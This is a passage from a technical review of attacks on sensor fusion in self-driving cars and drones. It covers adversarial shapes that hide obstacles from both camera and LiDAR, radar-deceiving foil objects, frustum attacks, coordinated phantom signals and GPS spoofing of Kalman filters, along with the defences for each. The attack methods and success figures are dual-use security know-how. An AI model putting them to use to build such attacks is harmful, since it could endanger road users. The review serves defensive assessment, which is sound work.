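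The most important limit is that the attacker never attacked more than one LiDAR. Lee and colleagues expect that an attacker would need a device for every LiDAR that can see the object, and they knew of no published attack that did this. The experiment therefore measured how well the car withstands an attack on one LiDAR, but not what an attack on all of them would require.

Adding identical sensors may not raise that cost much. Earlier, the cost of an attack included a development cost $D$ and an equipment price $E$. Attacking $m$ identical sensors costs about $D + mE$, because the attacker develops the method once and then buys more equipment. Suppose development costs $30,000 and each laser set costs $2,300, the price of the parts in Sato and colleagues' experiment. Attacking three LiDARs instead of one then raises the total from $32,300 to $36,900, or 14%. This sum leaves out the added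 difficulty of keeping three lasers aimed at once. Adding a radar to the LiDAR instead would force the attacker to pay a second development cost, unless they found a single object that deceives both.

The distance between LiDARs also matters, because one attack may affect two that are close together. Seen from 30 metres away, two LiDARs mounted 55 centimetres apart are separated by only about one degree, and two mounted 7 centimetres apart by much less. One widened beam might reach both, though it would be weaker at each. High-frequency removal does not depend on the LiDAR's timing, so the same pulses could in principle disturb both. Attacks without a laser also tend to affect identical LiDARs together. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to make a LiDAR miss real objects or report false ones, and a mirror reflects the pulses of every LiDAR that faces it. LiDARs mounted far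 apart would receive different reflections, which the software could compare.

Copies of a sensor still protect against dirt and hardware faults. They also measure the same quantity, so the software can compare their readings directly, and each copy counts fully towards the $2s+1$ limit if the attacker has to corrupt them separately. Using different LiDAR models may provide some of the benefit of adding a different kind of sensor, because an attack tuned to one model's fingerprint may fail on another's.

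### What a drone pays for another sensor

On a robotaxi, the main objection to extra sensors is price. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) suggests redundant LiDARs as a simple defense against spoofing but notes that multiple sensors are expensive. A drone also has to keep every sensor in the air. In an idealised model of hovering, the power needed by a drone of mass $m$ is

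$$P = \sqrt{\frac{(mg)^3}{2\rho R}},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\rho$ the density of the air and $R$ the total area swept by the rotors. Power therefore grows with $m^{3/2}$, faster than the mass itself.

Suppose a 1-kilogram drone needs 150 watts to hover, and the designer adds a sensor that weighs 100 grams and uses 8 watts. The heavier drone needs 173 watts to hover and 181 in total, so a 30-minute flight shrinks to about 25 minutes. On a 10-kilogram drone that needs 1,500 watts, the same sensor shortens the flight by only 2%. These masses and powers are invented, but they show why a sensor may make sense on a large drone but not on a small one.

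If the operator can afford to lose drones, the money for an extra sensor could instead buy more drones. With $100,000, an operator can buy 100 drones at $1,000 each, or 71 if each also carries a $400 sensor. The sensor is the better purchase only if it raises each drone's chance of completing its mission by a factor of more than 1.4, for example from 50% to above 70%. These success rates have to be measured under attack, because identical drones share the same weaknesses. If one jammer stops them all, buying more doesn't help, while a sensor that still works under jamming could be worth far more than its price.

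Combining the sensors already on board may be the least expensive way to improve protection. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot combine readings from several sensors in an extended Kalman filter, so a large false reading from one sensor is often not enough to mislead the drone. The survey also describes work by Mo and colleagues on a class of linear control systems, in which an attacker who corrupted some of the readings could destabilise the system without triggering its failure detector.

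## Checking for attacks that deceive several sensors at once

An attacker can deceive several sensors at once in two ways. One, which engineers call a common-mode attack, is to put an object on the road with a shape, surface or material that misleads every sensor that observes it. The other is to send each sensor its own false signal. The attacker then has to make the signals match in both position and time, which a fixed object does not require.

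### One shape for a camera and a LiDAR

A sticker barely affects a LiDAR, so Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed an object's shape instead. Moving part of a traffic cone's surface by a few centimetres slightly shifts the points from which laser pulses return, and changes the cone's outline and shading in the camera image. They left the colour alone because an odd colour would attract attention.

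Both sensors still record the cone accurately, but the neural networks that process their data make errors. Apollo's LiDAR detector, for example, divides the space around the car into cells and summarises the points in each one. Small changes in the cone's shape alter these summaries, and certain combinations of changes lower the network's confidence score so much that it doesn't report the cone.

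To find a shape that works on both networks, Cao and colleagues used a version of expectation over transformation, the method behind the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. In simplified form, they solved

$$\min_{S'} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, q_C(t(S')) + q_L(t(S')) + \lambda R(S', S) \,\big].$$

Here $S$ is the normal cone and $S'$ the altered one, each described by a mesh of corner points. The camera detector's confidence that an object is present is $q_C$, and the LiDAR detector's is $q_L$. Each $t$ is a position and angle of the object relative to the car, and $R$ penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print. In the main tests, no corner point could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

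The search depends on detailed knowledge of both networks. When Cao and colleagues moved the corner points at random by a similar average distance, both detectors missed the cone in only 8% of scenes. A search that could score candidate shapes but not compute gradients succeeded in 9% of scenes after trying 2,000 candidates in each. The full method hid the cone in every scene. Someone who simply dents a cone is therefore unlikely to succeed, though a better search without gradients may exist.

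The targets were four pairs of detectors, each combining a LiDAR model from one of two versions of Apollo with either Apollo's camera model or YOLO v3, which Autoware includes. The attacker knew the models fully and had recordings of the chosen road. An attempt counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, in which case no rule for merging their results could recover it.

| Test | Sensors | Normal object | Altered object |
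|---|---|---|---|
| Cone or bench rendered into 100 recorded scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Detected in all | Missed in all |
| Child's toy car rendered into 100 recorded scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Detected in all | Missed in 91% to 97% |
| 75-centimetre cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Small cone on a model road | Camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
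| Simulated drive at 30 km/h | Camera and LiDAR | Car stopped in all 100 runs | Car hit the cone in all 100 runs |

The rendered scenes are good evidence that these camera and LiDAR models share a weakness. The average success rate stayed above 95% at distances between 5 and 35 metres.

The physical evidence is more limited because Cao and colleagues lost access to their test vehicle before they could try both sensors at full size. They instead built a model road at a scale of about 1 to 7 and used a phone camera and a small LiDAR. The attack succeeded at 18 of 20 positions, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 70% and 99%. At full size, the positions would all fall within an area 40 centimetres across and 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, whereas Cao and colleagues give the braking distance at 25 mph as 7 metres. The trial shows that a printed shape can fool real sensors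 of both kinds, but it did not test the distance at which a car would have to start braking.

All 100 simulated runs ended in a collision, but every run used the same cone on the same single-lane road, so the result may not apply to other objects or roads. The runs do show that missed detections can last long enough to cause a crash.

An attacker who lacks the exact models can design the object for one pair of detectors and try it on another. In the rendered scenes, this succeeded about 75% of the time on average, but two of the three alternative pairs share a detector with the original pair, so the attack often had to transfer to only one new model. The figure therefore probably overstates how well such an object would work against an unfamiliar car.

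Cao and colleagues also tested defenses. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the attack's success rate for the cone to 66% without making the detectors miss normal cones. Retraining YOLO v3 on altered objects lowered the attack's success rate for the bench to 69%. The attacker could not adapt to the defense in either test.

### One object for many cars

Cao and colleagues attacked systems that compare finished detections. They left for later work the systems that merge sensor data inside a neural network. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked detectors that fuse image and LiDAR features. They placed an altered object on another vehicle to hide that vehicle from the detector.

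A single design hid different host vehicles, so an attacker could reuse it. Khan and colleagues classify the attacker as gray-box. They list two recorded driving datasets, KITTI and Xenith, but no real-world test conditions, so the finding is stronger evidence about the detectors than about how a printed object would perform in traffic.

Tu and colleagues also found that an attack can create false objects far from the altered one. They trace this to the step that projects image features into 3D space. A pixel gives a direction but no distance, so features from a nearby surface can be assigned to a distant location in the same direction. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 30 centimetres wide at 10 metres covers 30 pixels. At 60 metres, 30 pixels span 1.8 metres, about the width of a car, so a small patch can supply the image features for a whole car much farther away.

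Training the detector on attacked examples, together with a step that removes noise from its internal features, made it significantly more robust. Designers who use feature-level fusion can test for the same problem by checking the whole scene, including areas far from the object, for new detections.

### Three materials for three sensors

Radar is a natural addition to a camera and a LiDAR because radio waves respond to surfaces differently from light. Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder, but warned that changes in shape can affect radar data too. Zhu and colleagues then built an object to attack all three sensors. It is a piece of cardboard covered with metal foil and a colour patch. To hide a car, an attacker would use drones to hold one or more of these objects in front of it.

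Each part of the object affects a different sensor. The colour patch misleads the camera's neural network. The cardboard adds laser returns or blocks those from the car behind it, which changes the point cloud. The foil acts like a mirror for radio waves, so a tilted sheet reflects the radar's signal away from the receiver. The car's echo then falls below the level at which the radar reports an object. Lowering that level would cause false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

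Zhu and colleagues varied each property in 100 scenes from KITTI and recorded the change in each detector's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the object's location changed the confidence of all three detectors by between 0.81 and 0.94. Orientation changed the radar's confidence by 0.65, but the LiDAR's by only 0.15 and the camera's by 0.12. Colour affected only the camera. Once the attacker has found locations that work for all three sensors, they can adjust colour for the camera and orientation for the radar with little effect on the others. Sensors that use different physical principles therefore give limited protection here, because the attacker can deal with most of the differences separately.

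Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras or LiDARs in different positions. Mounting sensors far apart could take advantage of the dependence on location, but the benefit shrinks as the distance to the object grows. If an object hangs a distance $g$ in front of the target and $d$ from the sensors, two sensors a distance $b$ apart see it against points on the target that are $bg/d$ apart. For an object 2 metres in front of a parked car and sensors 1 metre apart, those points are 40 centimetres apart when the sensors are 5 metres from the object and 10 centimetres apart when they are 20 metres away. Spreading sensors across a roof therefore helps least when the object is far away, which is when the car has the most time to brake.

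Zhu and colleagues tested the attack by driving a Lincoln sedan, fitted with a LiDAR, a camera and a 77-gigahertz radar, towards a Honda sedan. They used YOLO v3 to detect objects in the camera images and PointPillars to detect them in the LiDAR data, and report that two small objects continuously hid the Honda. In a summary, they say they counted the Honda as detected in any frame where at least one sensor found it. This corresponds to the any-one rule, under which hiding an object is normally hardest for the attacker.

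The assumptions favour the attacker in other respects. The attacker knows the whole fusion system, can choose the road, the weather and the target vehicle, and optimises the objects for that scene in advance, but cannot read the victim's live sensor data. One suitable scene may be enough to cause a single crash, but the result does not show how often the objects would work on a road the attacker had not prepared for. Of the three studies of physical objects, this one provides the best evidence that adding radar does not rule out a common-mode attack.

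### False signals that agree

An attacker without a suitable object could send the camera and the LiDAR separate signals that represent the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom* by editing recorded data from 400 KITTI scenes, adding an image patch and a matching cluster of points 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. In the attack they propose, one device would project an infrared pattern for the camera and another would inject points into the LiDAR's data, but they built neither device.

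Half the scenes received a false car and half a false pedestrian. The detector reported 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians with the right label, in the right place and with a confidence above 0.5. That is 342 of 400, or 85.5%, with a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

Khan and Hasan report no run with the false points alone, so readers cannot tell from the number whether the image patch made any difference. The detector, PointPillars, was designed to find objects in LiDAR data alone. Zhu and colleagues use it as their LiDAR model, and a review by Khan, Hasan and others lists it among LiDAR algorithms. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it. But for one illustrated scene, they attribute the false pedestrian to the injected points without mentioning the patch.

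Three more runs on the same scenes would settle the question. The table sets out what to expect in two extreme cases.

| Data added to the scene | If the system requires both sensors to agree | If the detector uses only LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Points and a matching patch | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Points only | Much lower | About 85.5% |
| Patch only | Much lower | Near zero |
| Points, with the patch in the wrong place | Much lower | About 85.5% |

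The published result fits both columns, so it does not establish that the attack defeated a check between sensors. It does show that PointPillars usually accepts realistic points copied into a scene. This is unsurprising because Khan and Hasan built the false objects from real cars and pedestrians in KITTI, and a detector that rejected such points would also miss many real people. Comparing the 85.5% with PointPillars' detection rate for real objects at the same distances would show whether it is unusual.

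The result for pedestrians is also weaker because the detected false pedestrians had a median confidence score of 0.56, only slightly above the cutoff of 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.56 would have rejected about half of them, but it might also have rejected real pedestrians.

Khan and colleagues include a similar simulation in their review, using a single scene. PointPillars gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car 0.43. They conclude that fusion is vulnerable if an attacker can produce such data, but they do not claim that the equipment would work on a road.

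### What a physical version would require

The false LiDAR points must project onto the same pixels as the false camera image, so the attacker needs the calibration between the two sensors. Khan and Hasan assume that the attacker can estimate it from outside the car. The signals must also arrive in the same processing cycle. A typical LiDAR scan takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and Khan and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have to align the signals within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.

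Even an error within that range can be too large. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts the false image by one degree. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is about 17 pixels. A person 50 centimetres wide covers 25 pixels at 20 metres, so the false image and points would overlap across only about a third of that width. At 40 metres the person covers 12 or 13 pixels, and the two would not overlap.

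An attacker who projects the pattern onto the road, which Khan and Hasan give as an example, must also move it as the car approaches. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the attacker wants to draw a pedestrian's waist 1 metre above the ground and 20 metres away. The line of sight through that point meets the road 60 metres from the camera, so the attacker has to project the waist there. After the car has moved 5 metres forward, the projection must have moved 10 metres towards the car's starting point for the false pedestrian to appear to stay still. Anything higher than the camera appears above the horizon, where there is no road to project onto. A wall or another vehicle could serve as a screen, but only in certain places.

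The attacker would have to sustain this match. At ten LiDAR scans per second, a tracker that requires six consistent detections takes 0.6 seconds to get them, and a car at 40 km/h travels nearly 7 metres in that time.

Hardware also affects whether an attack works. Sato and colleagues could make a chosen shape appear in the data from only one of the LiDARs they measured, an older model. The camera's infrared filter is another obstacle, and Khan and colleagues note that overcoming it takes far more laser power. Too much power, however, saturates the image and may lower the detector's confidence.

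An attacker may also be able to avoid coordinating attacks on several sensors. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that changes only the LiDAR data while keeping it consistent with the camera image.

### Whether fusion adds a weakness of its own

Khan and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to keep a car safe. Their conclusion could mean that fusion fails to stop some attacks, or that it allows attacks that would fail against a car with one sensor. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

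In Cao and colleagues' simulated drives, both detectors missed the cone, so the fusion step had no detection to work with. A car using either detector alone would have missed the cone too. The attack shows that fusion can fail to help, but it does not exploit a flaw in fusion. The distant false objects that Tu and colleagues found are better evidence that fusion adds a weakness, because they arise in the step that joins the two kinds of data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fusion does not inherently make perception robust, but they disturbed one sensor at a time, so their results are of little use for judging attacks that deceive several sensors at once.

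An attacker would need only a projector to show a phantom to a car that relied on a camera alone. With fusion, the attacker also needs a second device and has to match it to the projector. Coordinated phantoms therefore would not show that fusion makes a car easier to deceive, even if the attack worked perfectly. Fusion would do harm here only if agreement between sensors made the car react more dangerously, for example by braking harder for an object that two sensors had confirmed.

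Zhu and colleagues provide some support for the view that fusion makes attacks much harder. They considered combining existing attacks on the three sensors and judged the necessary synchronisation "almost mission impossible". The radar attacks they reviewed needed either timing accurate to less than a nanosecond or a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance, so they had to develop a new object to avoid these requirements.

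None of these studies measured how much harder the attack became. Cao and colleagues came close when they limited how far the cone's surface could move. The attack succeeded in every scene with a limit of 2 centimetres, in 93% of scenes at 1 centimetre, and in 76% at half a centimetre. Repeating this test against the camera alone and the LiDAR alone would show how much more an attacker has to change the object to fool both sensors, and so how much more conspicuous the object has to be.

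Most of the added work also seems to go into developing the first object, so the average effort per attack falls if the design works on many cars and roads. On present evidence, diverse sensors are a strong defense against someone with only a printed sticker, and they make coordinated signals difficult to produce. They offer much less protection against someone who has the perception models and can place an object in the car's path. That attacker might be a criminal group whose target runs open-source software, or an army that has captured a drone.

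### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can start looking for shared weaknesses before anyone has built an attack.

- Which properties of one object affect more than one sensor? A table of shape, colour, material, position and orientation against each sensor shows where the attacker has to compromise and where they can adjust one property freely.
- What do the sensors share inside the vehicle? They may use the same clock or calibration file, and their detectors may have learned from the same recordings. Two networks that have never seen a damaged cone may both miss one.
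- Did the testers design a single object against all the detectors and the fusion step together, with full knowledge of each? Separate attacks on each sensor cannot answer this.
- Did they repeat the attack with each sensor's false data removed, and again with the false data out of alignment? Without these controls, a high success rate may describe only one sensor.
- Did a physical trial include every sensor at full size, from a distance at which the vehicle could still stop?
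- How much does the result depend on each sensor? Zhu and colleagues propose a method for estimating this, which can reveal a system that carries three sensors but relies mainly on one.
- How does the vehicle respond to something solid that it cannot label? The altered cone still reflects laser pulses, so the LiDAR data contain evidence of an obstacle even when both detectors miss it.

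## Choosing how to combine the sensors

An attacker who cannot build an object that deceives every sensor may still succeed by deceiving one. This depends on how the software combines the sensors' data, because some fusion methods rely mostly on a single sensor.

### How one sensor can decide the result

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR both measure the distance to the car ahead. The camera's distances are typically wrong by $\sigma_C = 2$ metres and the LiDAR's by $\sigma_L = 0.1$ metres, and the errors are independent. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error is

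$$\hat d = w_C\, d_C + w_L\, d_L, \qquad w_C = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_L^2}, \qquad w_L = 1 - w_C.$$

Here the camera gets a weight of 0.25% and the LiDAR 99.75%. If an attacker adds 5 metres to the LiDAR's distance, the fused distance grows by 4.99 metres, while adding 5 metres to the camera's distance increases it by about 1 centimetre.

Training pushes a fusion network in the same direction as this formula, although the network does not contain it. The network is trained to produce accurate output on recorded drives, which normally contain no attacks, so it comes to depend on whichever sensor was most informative in those recordings. That may be the LiDAR for an object's distance and the camera for its label.

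Because the weights add up to one, false data from a sensor with little weight can do little damage, but that sensor can also do little to correct another sensor's errors. If a fused system withstands attacks on its radar, it may simply be making little use of the radar.

Real networks are less predictable than this average. Their weights change with the input, and an attacker may be able to produce internal features far outside the normal range. A weight of 1% gives little protection if the attacker can make an error 100 times larger than the sensor's ordinary errors.

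### Cameras with radar

The camera-radar experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that a fused system can depend strongly on its camera. They applied eight disturbances to camera images and three to radar points from nuScenes. Of the five models tested, CRN and RADIANT detect objects, and the other three estimate the depth of each part of the scene. The table compares the effects of a severe disturbance of each sensor. Higher detection scores and lower depth errors are better.

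| Model and measure | Strongest vertical blur, camera | Depth errors of 200%, radar |
|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection score | 0.473 to 0.354 (down 25%) | 0.575 to 0.530 (down 8%) |
| RADIANT, detection score | 0.363 to 0.272 (down 25%) | 0.380 to 0.365 (down 4%) |
| Cam&mmWave, mean depth error | 2.04 to 10.42 (5.1 times) | 2.04 to 2.31 (up 13%) |
| DORN, mean depth error | 2.38 to 10.33 (4.3 times) | 2.26 to 2.64 (up 17%) |

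Only the relative changes are comparable, because the starting values differ between the columns for three of the four models and Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. More surprisingly, blurring the camera image harmed the depth estimates far more than corrupting the radar's distances did, even though radar measures distance directly. Even the mildest vertical blur multiplied Cam&mmWave's error by 3.5.

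The detection scores also stopped falling at nearly the same value under most disturbances. At full strength, six of the eight camera disturbances left CRN between 0.352 and 0.358, and seven of the eight left RADIANT between 0.270 and 0.272. Disturbances as different as rotation and out-of-focus blur are unlikely to produce such similar scores by chance. Probably the altered images no longer contributed anything useful and the remaining score came from other data.

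Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, but the cars that recorded nuScenes have six cameras. If the scores cover all six views, an average loss of 25% could hide an almost total loss of detections straight ahead, where the car is going. Or the radar may have made it possible to still detect some of the objects in front. Scoring the front view separately, with the front image blanked out, would show which explanation is right.

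The results do not show that cameras are easier to attack than radars, because there is no common scale for comparing an 80-pixel blur with a 200% depth error. A larger radar error is also not necessarily more harmful. A 200% error moves a radar point from 20 metres to 60, where it no longer fits the object in the camera image, so the model can discard it. Moving the same point by 2 metres might do more harm, because the point would still fit the object.

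These radars therefore offer little protection against a blurred or deceived camera. For better protection, a designer would have to train the system to give the radar more influence, or the vehicle would need a separate way to act on radar data when the camera detects nothing.

### Cameras with LiDAR

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about cameras paired with LiDAR in *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023). They found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, while attacks on the LiDAR had severe effects. They assumed an attacker who has compromised one sensor from within, for instance through malicious hardware or a software update, and can rewrite that sensor's measurements but can't access the car's other systems.

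Their evidence about the camera comes from EagerMOT, software that combines camera and LiDAR detections to track objects. Random errors of 100 pixels in the camera's bounding boxes barely changed the tracking, but errors of half a metre in the LiDAR's boxes made it much worse. With LiDAR alone, EagerMOT's tracking result was within 8.5% of its result with both sensors.

The LiDAR attacks were tested in a driving simulator on Apollo, using camera-LiDAR fusion. Inserting a false object into the LiDAR data made the car brake hard. Replaying earlier LiDAR data in reverse order made it crash into a stopped car, even though the camera images were genuine.

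This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' findings because each study combined the camera with a different sensor. When the other sensor is a radar that returns only a few points, the camera supplies most of the detail. LiDAR locates objects far more accurately than a camera, so software that fuses the two takes positions mainly from the LiDAR. The software still depends on the camera for things LiDAR cannot measure, such as the colour of a traffic light, but neither study tested these.

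Both studies also used camera disturbances that nobody had optimised. An optimised pattern is much more harmful, as Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, showed for six camera-LiDAR models. They left the LiDAR data untouched and began by finding the parts of the image where a change would do the most damage. They solved

$$\min_{p,\,m}\; L_{\text{hide}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{mask}},$$

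where $p$ is a set of new colours for the whole image and $m$ is a mask that controls how much of the new colour shows at each place. $L_{\text{hide}}$ is large when the model still detects objects, and $L_{\text{mask}}$ is large when the mask covers much of the image. The mask therefore shrinks to the areas where altered pixels do most to hide objects. A defender can use the same map to see where a model is vulnerable.

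For four of the models, those areas lay mainly on the objects. For the other two, both called BEVFusion, they covered the whole scene, including the road. Cheng and colleagues then used full access to each model to optimise two kinds of patch: one placed on the road and meant to hide everything near it, and one attached to a single target.

| Model | Detection score with a patch on the road | Loss of confidence in a patched target |
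|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 to 0.353 | 76% |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 to 0.553 | 69% |
| TransFusion | 0.758 to 0.759 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 to 0.808 | 83% |
| UVTR | 0.850 to 0.862 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 to 0.716 | 76% |

No design was best against both patches. MIT's BEVFusion lost the least confidence in a patched target but was vulnerable to a patch on the road, and TransFusion showed the reverse. Both BEVFusion models merge camera and LiDAR features on a shared map of the ground, which may be how a patch on the road affects objects beside it. A designer who expects patches on the road should therefore avoid these two models, but switching to another model will not protect a vehicle that carries a patch.

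The intact LiDAR data helped only a little. A patch on the target cut the average confidence of the six fused models from 0.728 to 0.156, a loss of 79%, compared with 90% for a model that used only cameras. A camera that has little influence on average can therefore still determine the result when an attacker has optimised its input.

The physical evidence is more limited. Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians with and without a printed patch and placed the photographs in 30 recorded frames. With the patch, the average detection confidence for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. However, the experiment kept the original LiDAR data, so no LiDAR scanned the patch, and it did not include a moving car.

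### Exploiting the camera's missing depth

The most efficient LiDAR attack on fused systems exploits a single camera's inability to measure distance. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tried adding false LiDAR points where the camera image showed no object. This generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models. Nearly 40% of the detections from the fourth, EPNet, were false even without an attack.

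The researchers then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real car, as seen from the victim. These points project onto the car's pixels, so the image appears consistent with them. The region that projects onto one object is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which gives the frustum attack its name. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the victim's software.

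In one example, 20 random points 7 metres behind a real car moved the detected box to the false position, even though the car had returned 238 points. Across the KITTI recordings, an attacker could create a false object for nearly every target between 15 and 60 metres away, though one model was somewhat more resistant at longer distances. At 35 metres, the attacker could also hide about half of the real cars from every model except EPNet.

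These figures assume an attacker who chooses the best possible settings. Hallyburton and colleagues tried between 2 and 200 points at many distances and counted a target as vulnerable if any combination worked. A single attempt with fixed settings would succeed less often.

The attack can also mislead a tracker. On a simulated motorway, five false detections over one second, each made with 60 points, made a car driving at constant speed appear to accelerate away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up towards the car. The false positions changed gradually enough to pass the tracker's test for implausible jumps.

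The laboratory demonstration used a VLP-16, the only LiDAR on which Sato and colleagues could later draw a chosen shape, and both the laser and the victim were stationary. The simulated points were scattered by only about 10 centimetres along the line of sight. Randomised timing can scatter points by metres, so it should make the laser version of the attack much harder, but it does not protect against the attacker in *What Would Trojans Do?*, who rewrites the LiDAR's data from within.

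A natural remedy is to give the camera system a measure of distance. Software can estimate it from the size of an object in the image, but only roughly. A car 1.5 metres tall at 25 metres looks exactly like one 1.92 metres tall at 32 metres, and both heights are common. Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, recommends stereo cameras in Cosmos' *Warning*, or sharing data between nearby vehicles. Two cameras a distance $b$ apart measure depth $Z$ with an error of about

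$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{f\,b}\,\delta,$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $\delta$ the error in matching a point between the two images. With $f = 1{,}000$, $b = 0.5$ metres and an error of half a pixel, the depth error is 0.6 metres at 25 metres and 3.6 metres at 60 metres. A car could therefore recognise a 7-metre shift easily at the shorter distance and less reliably at the longer one. A small drone with cameras 10 centimetres apart would already have an error of 3 metres at 25 metres.

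Pajic considers the attack a minor concern for ordinary cars, because few people would bother to aim lasers at them, but a greater concern for military vehicles.

### A camera that can only filter

A camera may correctly detect an obstacle but be unable to make the car stop. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues tested this on Autoware in a simulator (*Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, poster, 2025). They erased a parked car's LiDAR points as often as Sato and colleagues' laser had in the road experiment, and counted how often the simulated vehicle hit the parked car.

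The vehicle crashed in all five runs with LiDAR alone, in all five with LiDAR and cameras, and in all five with a third configuration that used a different fusion detector. Five crashes in five runs are compatible with a true crash rate as low as about 50%, so these results alone cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the cameras.

The structure of the software is better evidence. In one branch, Autoware groups nearby LiDAR points into clusters, projects each cluster onto the image, and measures its overlap with the boxes from the camera's detector. A cluster becomes an object only if the overlap exceeds a threshold. If an attacker erases an object's LiDAR points, no cluster forms, and the software discards the camera's correct detection. The neural detectors in the other branch also need LiDAR points as input.

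Autoware's camera therefore acts as a filter. It can reject a false cluster, which makes it harder for an attacker to create a fake object, but it cannot restore a missing cluster. This corresponds to requiring all sensors to agree, the rule that makes it easiest for an attacker to hide an object. A buyer could not tell this from a specification that lists both cameras and LiDAR, and would have to ask whether each sensor can make the car brake on its own.

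### The same weakness in positioning

Fusion for positioning has a similar problem, except that the dominant sensor can change from one moment to the next. A robotaxi typically estimates its position with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from the inertial sensors with satellite positions and with LiDAR scans matched to a map. In one dimension, the filter updates its estimate $\hat x$ with a satellite position $z$ as follows:

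$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + K\,(z - \hat x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the filter's current estimate and $R$ is the variance of the satellite position. The weight $K$ approaches 1 when the filter's estimate is uncertain. Many filters also reject a measurement that lies too far from the estimate, for example more than three standard deviations away.

Suppose the filter's estimate is correct, satellite positions have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a spoofer shifts them by 50 centimetres. The filter's response depends on how well the LiDAR matching has been working.

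| | LiDAR matching reliable | LiDAR matching uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the filter's estimate | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Weight $K$ of the satellite position | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Size of the false shift | 4.5 standard deviations | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Result | Filter rejects it | Estimate moves by 45 cm |

The error can then sustain itself. After accepting the false position, the filter calculates that its new estimate has a standard deviation of only 9.5 centimetres. If the LiDAR matching recovers and gives the true position to within 5 centimetres, that position lies 4.2 standard deviations from the estimate. The filter rejects it as an error and continues to follow the spoofed signal.

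Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in a production-grade fusion system for self-driving cars and called it a take-over. In their attack, the attacker follows the car and applies a small constant shift until the car begins to drift, which indicates that its filter has become uncertain. The attacker then increases the shift rapidly. In simulated attacks on six recorded drives, the false position grew large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%.

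Those rates apply to the best settings for each recording. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings in advance, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They assumed that the attacker could precisely spoof a moving car's receiver while measuring the car's position in its lane, which is difficult on a real road. However, the attacker's patience matters as much as their equipment, because an attack that fails at one moment may work a minute later.

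On a small drone without LiDAR or a map, the filter's estimate is uncertain most of the time. The inertial estimate drifts, $P$ grows, and the filter gives nearly all the weight to the satellite receiver. A designer can lower that weight only by adding another source of position, such as a camera that recognises the ground below.

### What designers can change

Designers have four main ways to reduce the influence of a deceived sensor.

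| Option | What it guarantees | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | False data from one sensor cannot change another sensor's detections | Loses faint evidence that counts only when combined |
| Sensor dropout in training | Nothing formal; prepares the model for missing data | Depends on how often training removes each sensor |
| Reliability weighting | Nothing, unless the designer caps each weight | Potentially large with a cap |
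| Certified methods | Output stays the same if the attacker alters no more than a stated number of pixels or points | Large, since each prediction uses a small sample of the data |

Late fusion can merge either the sensors' finished detections or their tracks. *What Would Trojans Do?* compares four designs under LiDAR attacks on 36 KITTI scenes. The columns for false and shifted objects give the share of scenes in which an attack made the software detect a danger that did not exist. The last column gives the average number of additional real objects the tracker missed per frame.

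| Design | False object | Shifted object | Removed object: extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% | 65% | 0.49 |
| Camera and LiDAR detections in one tracker | 56% | 60% | 0.06 |
| The same, with a check for disagreement | 25% | 35% | 0.42 |
| Separate tracks for each sensor, merged afterwards | 3% | 0% | 0.43 |

Separate tracks almost eliminated false dangers. They also worked against shifted objects, because this design estimates distance from the camera image too, and a large shift no longer matches that estimate. But they lost nearly all the protection that ordinary fusion provided against removed objects, because the design treats an object that appears in only one sensor's data as false. Deleting a real car from the LiDAR data therefore makes the software drop the car.

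The cause is the rule for merging the tracks, not the decision to keep them separate. A designer could keep the separate tracks and brake for an object in either, though this would cause more false alarms. The paper's introduction also overstates the result. It gives a rate of safety-critical incidents below 5% for every attack, but the results include a rate of 14% for reversed LiDAR data on KITTI.

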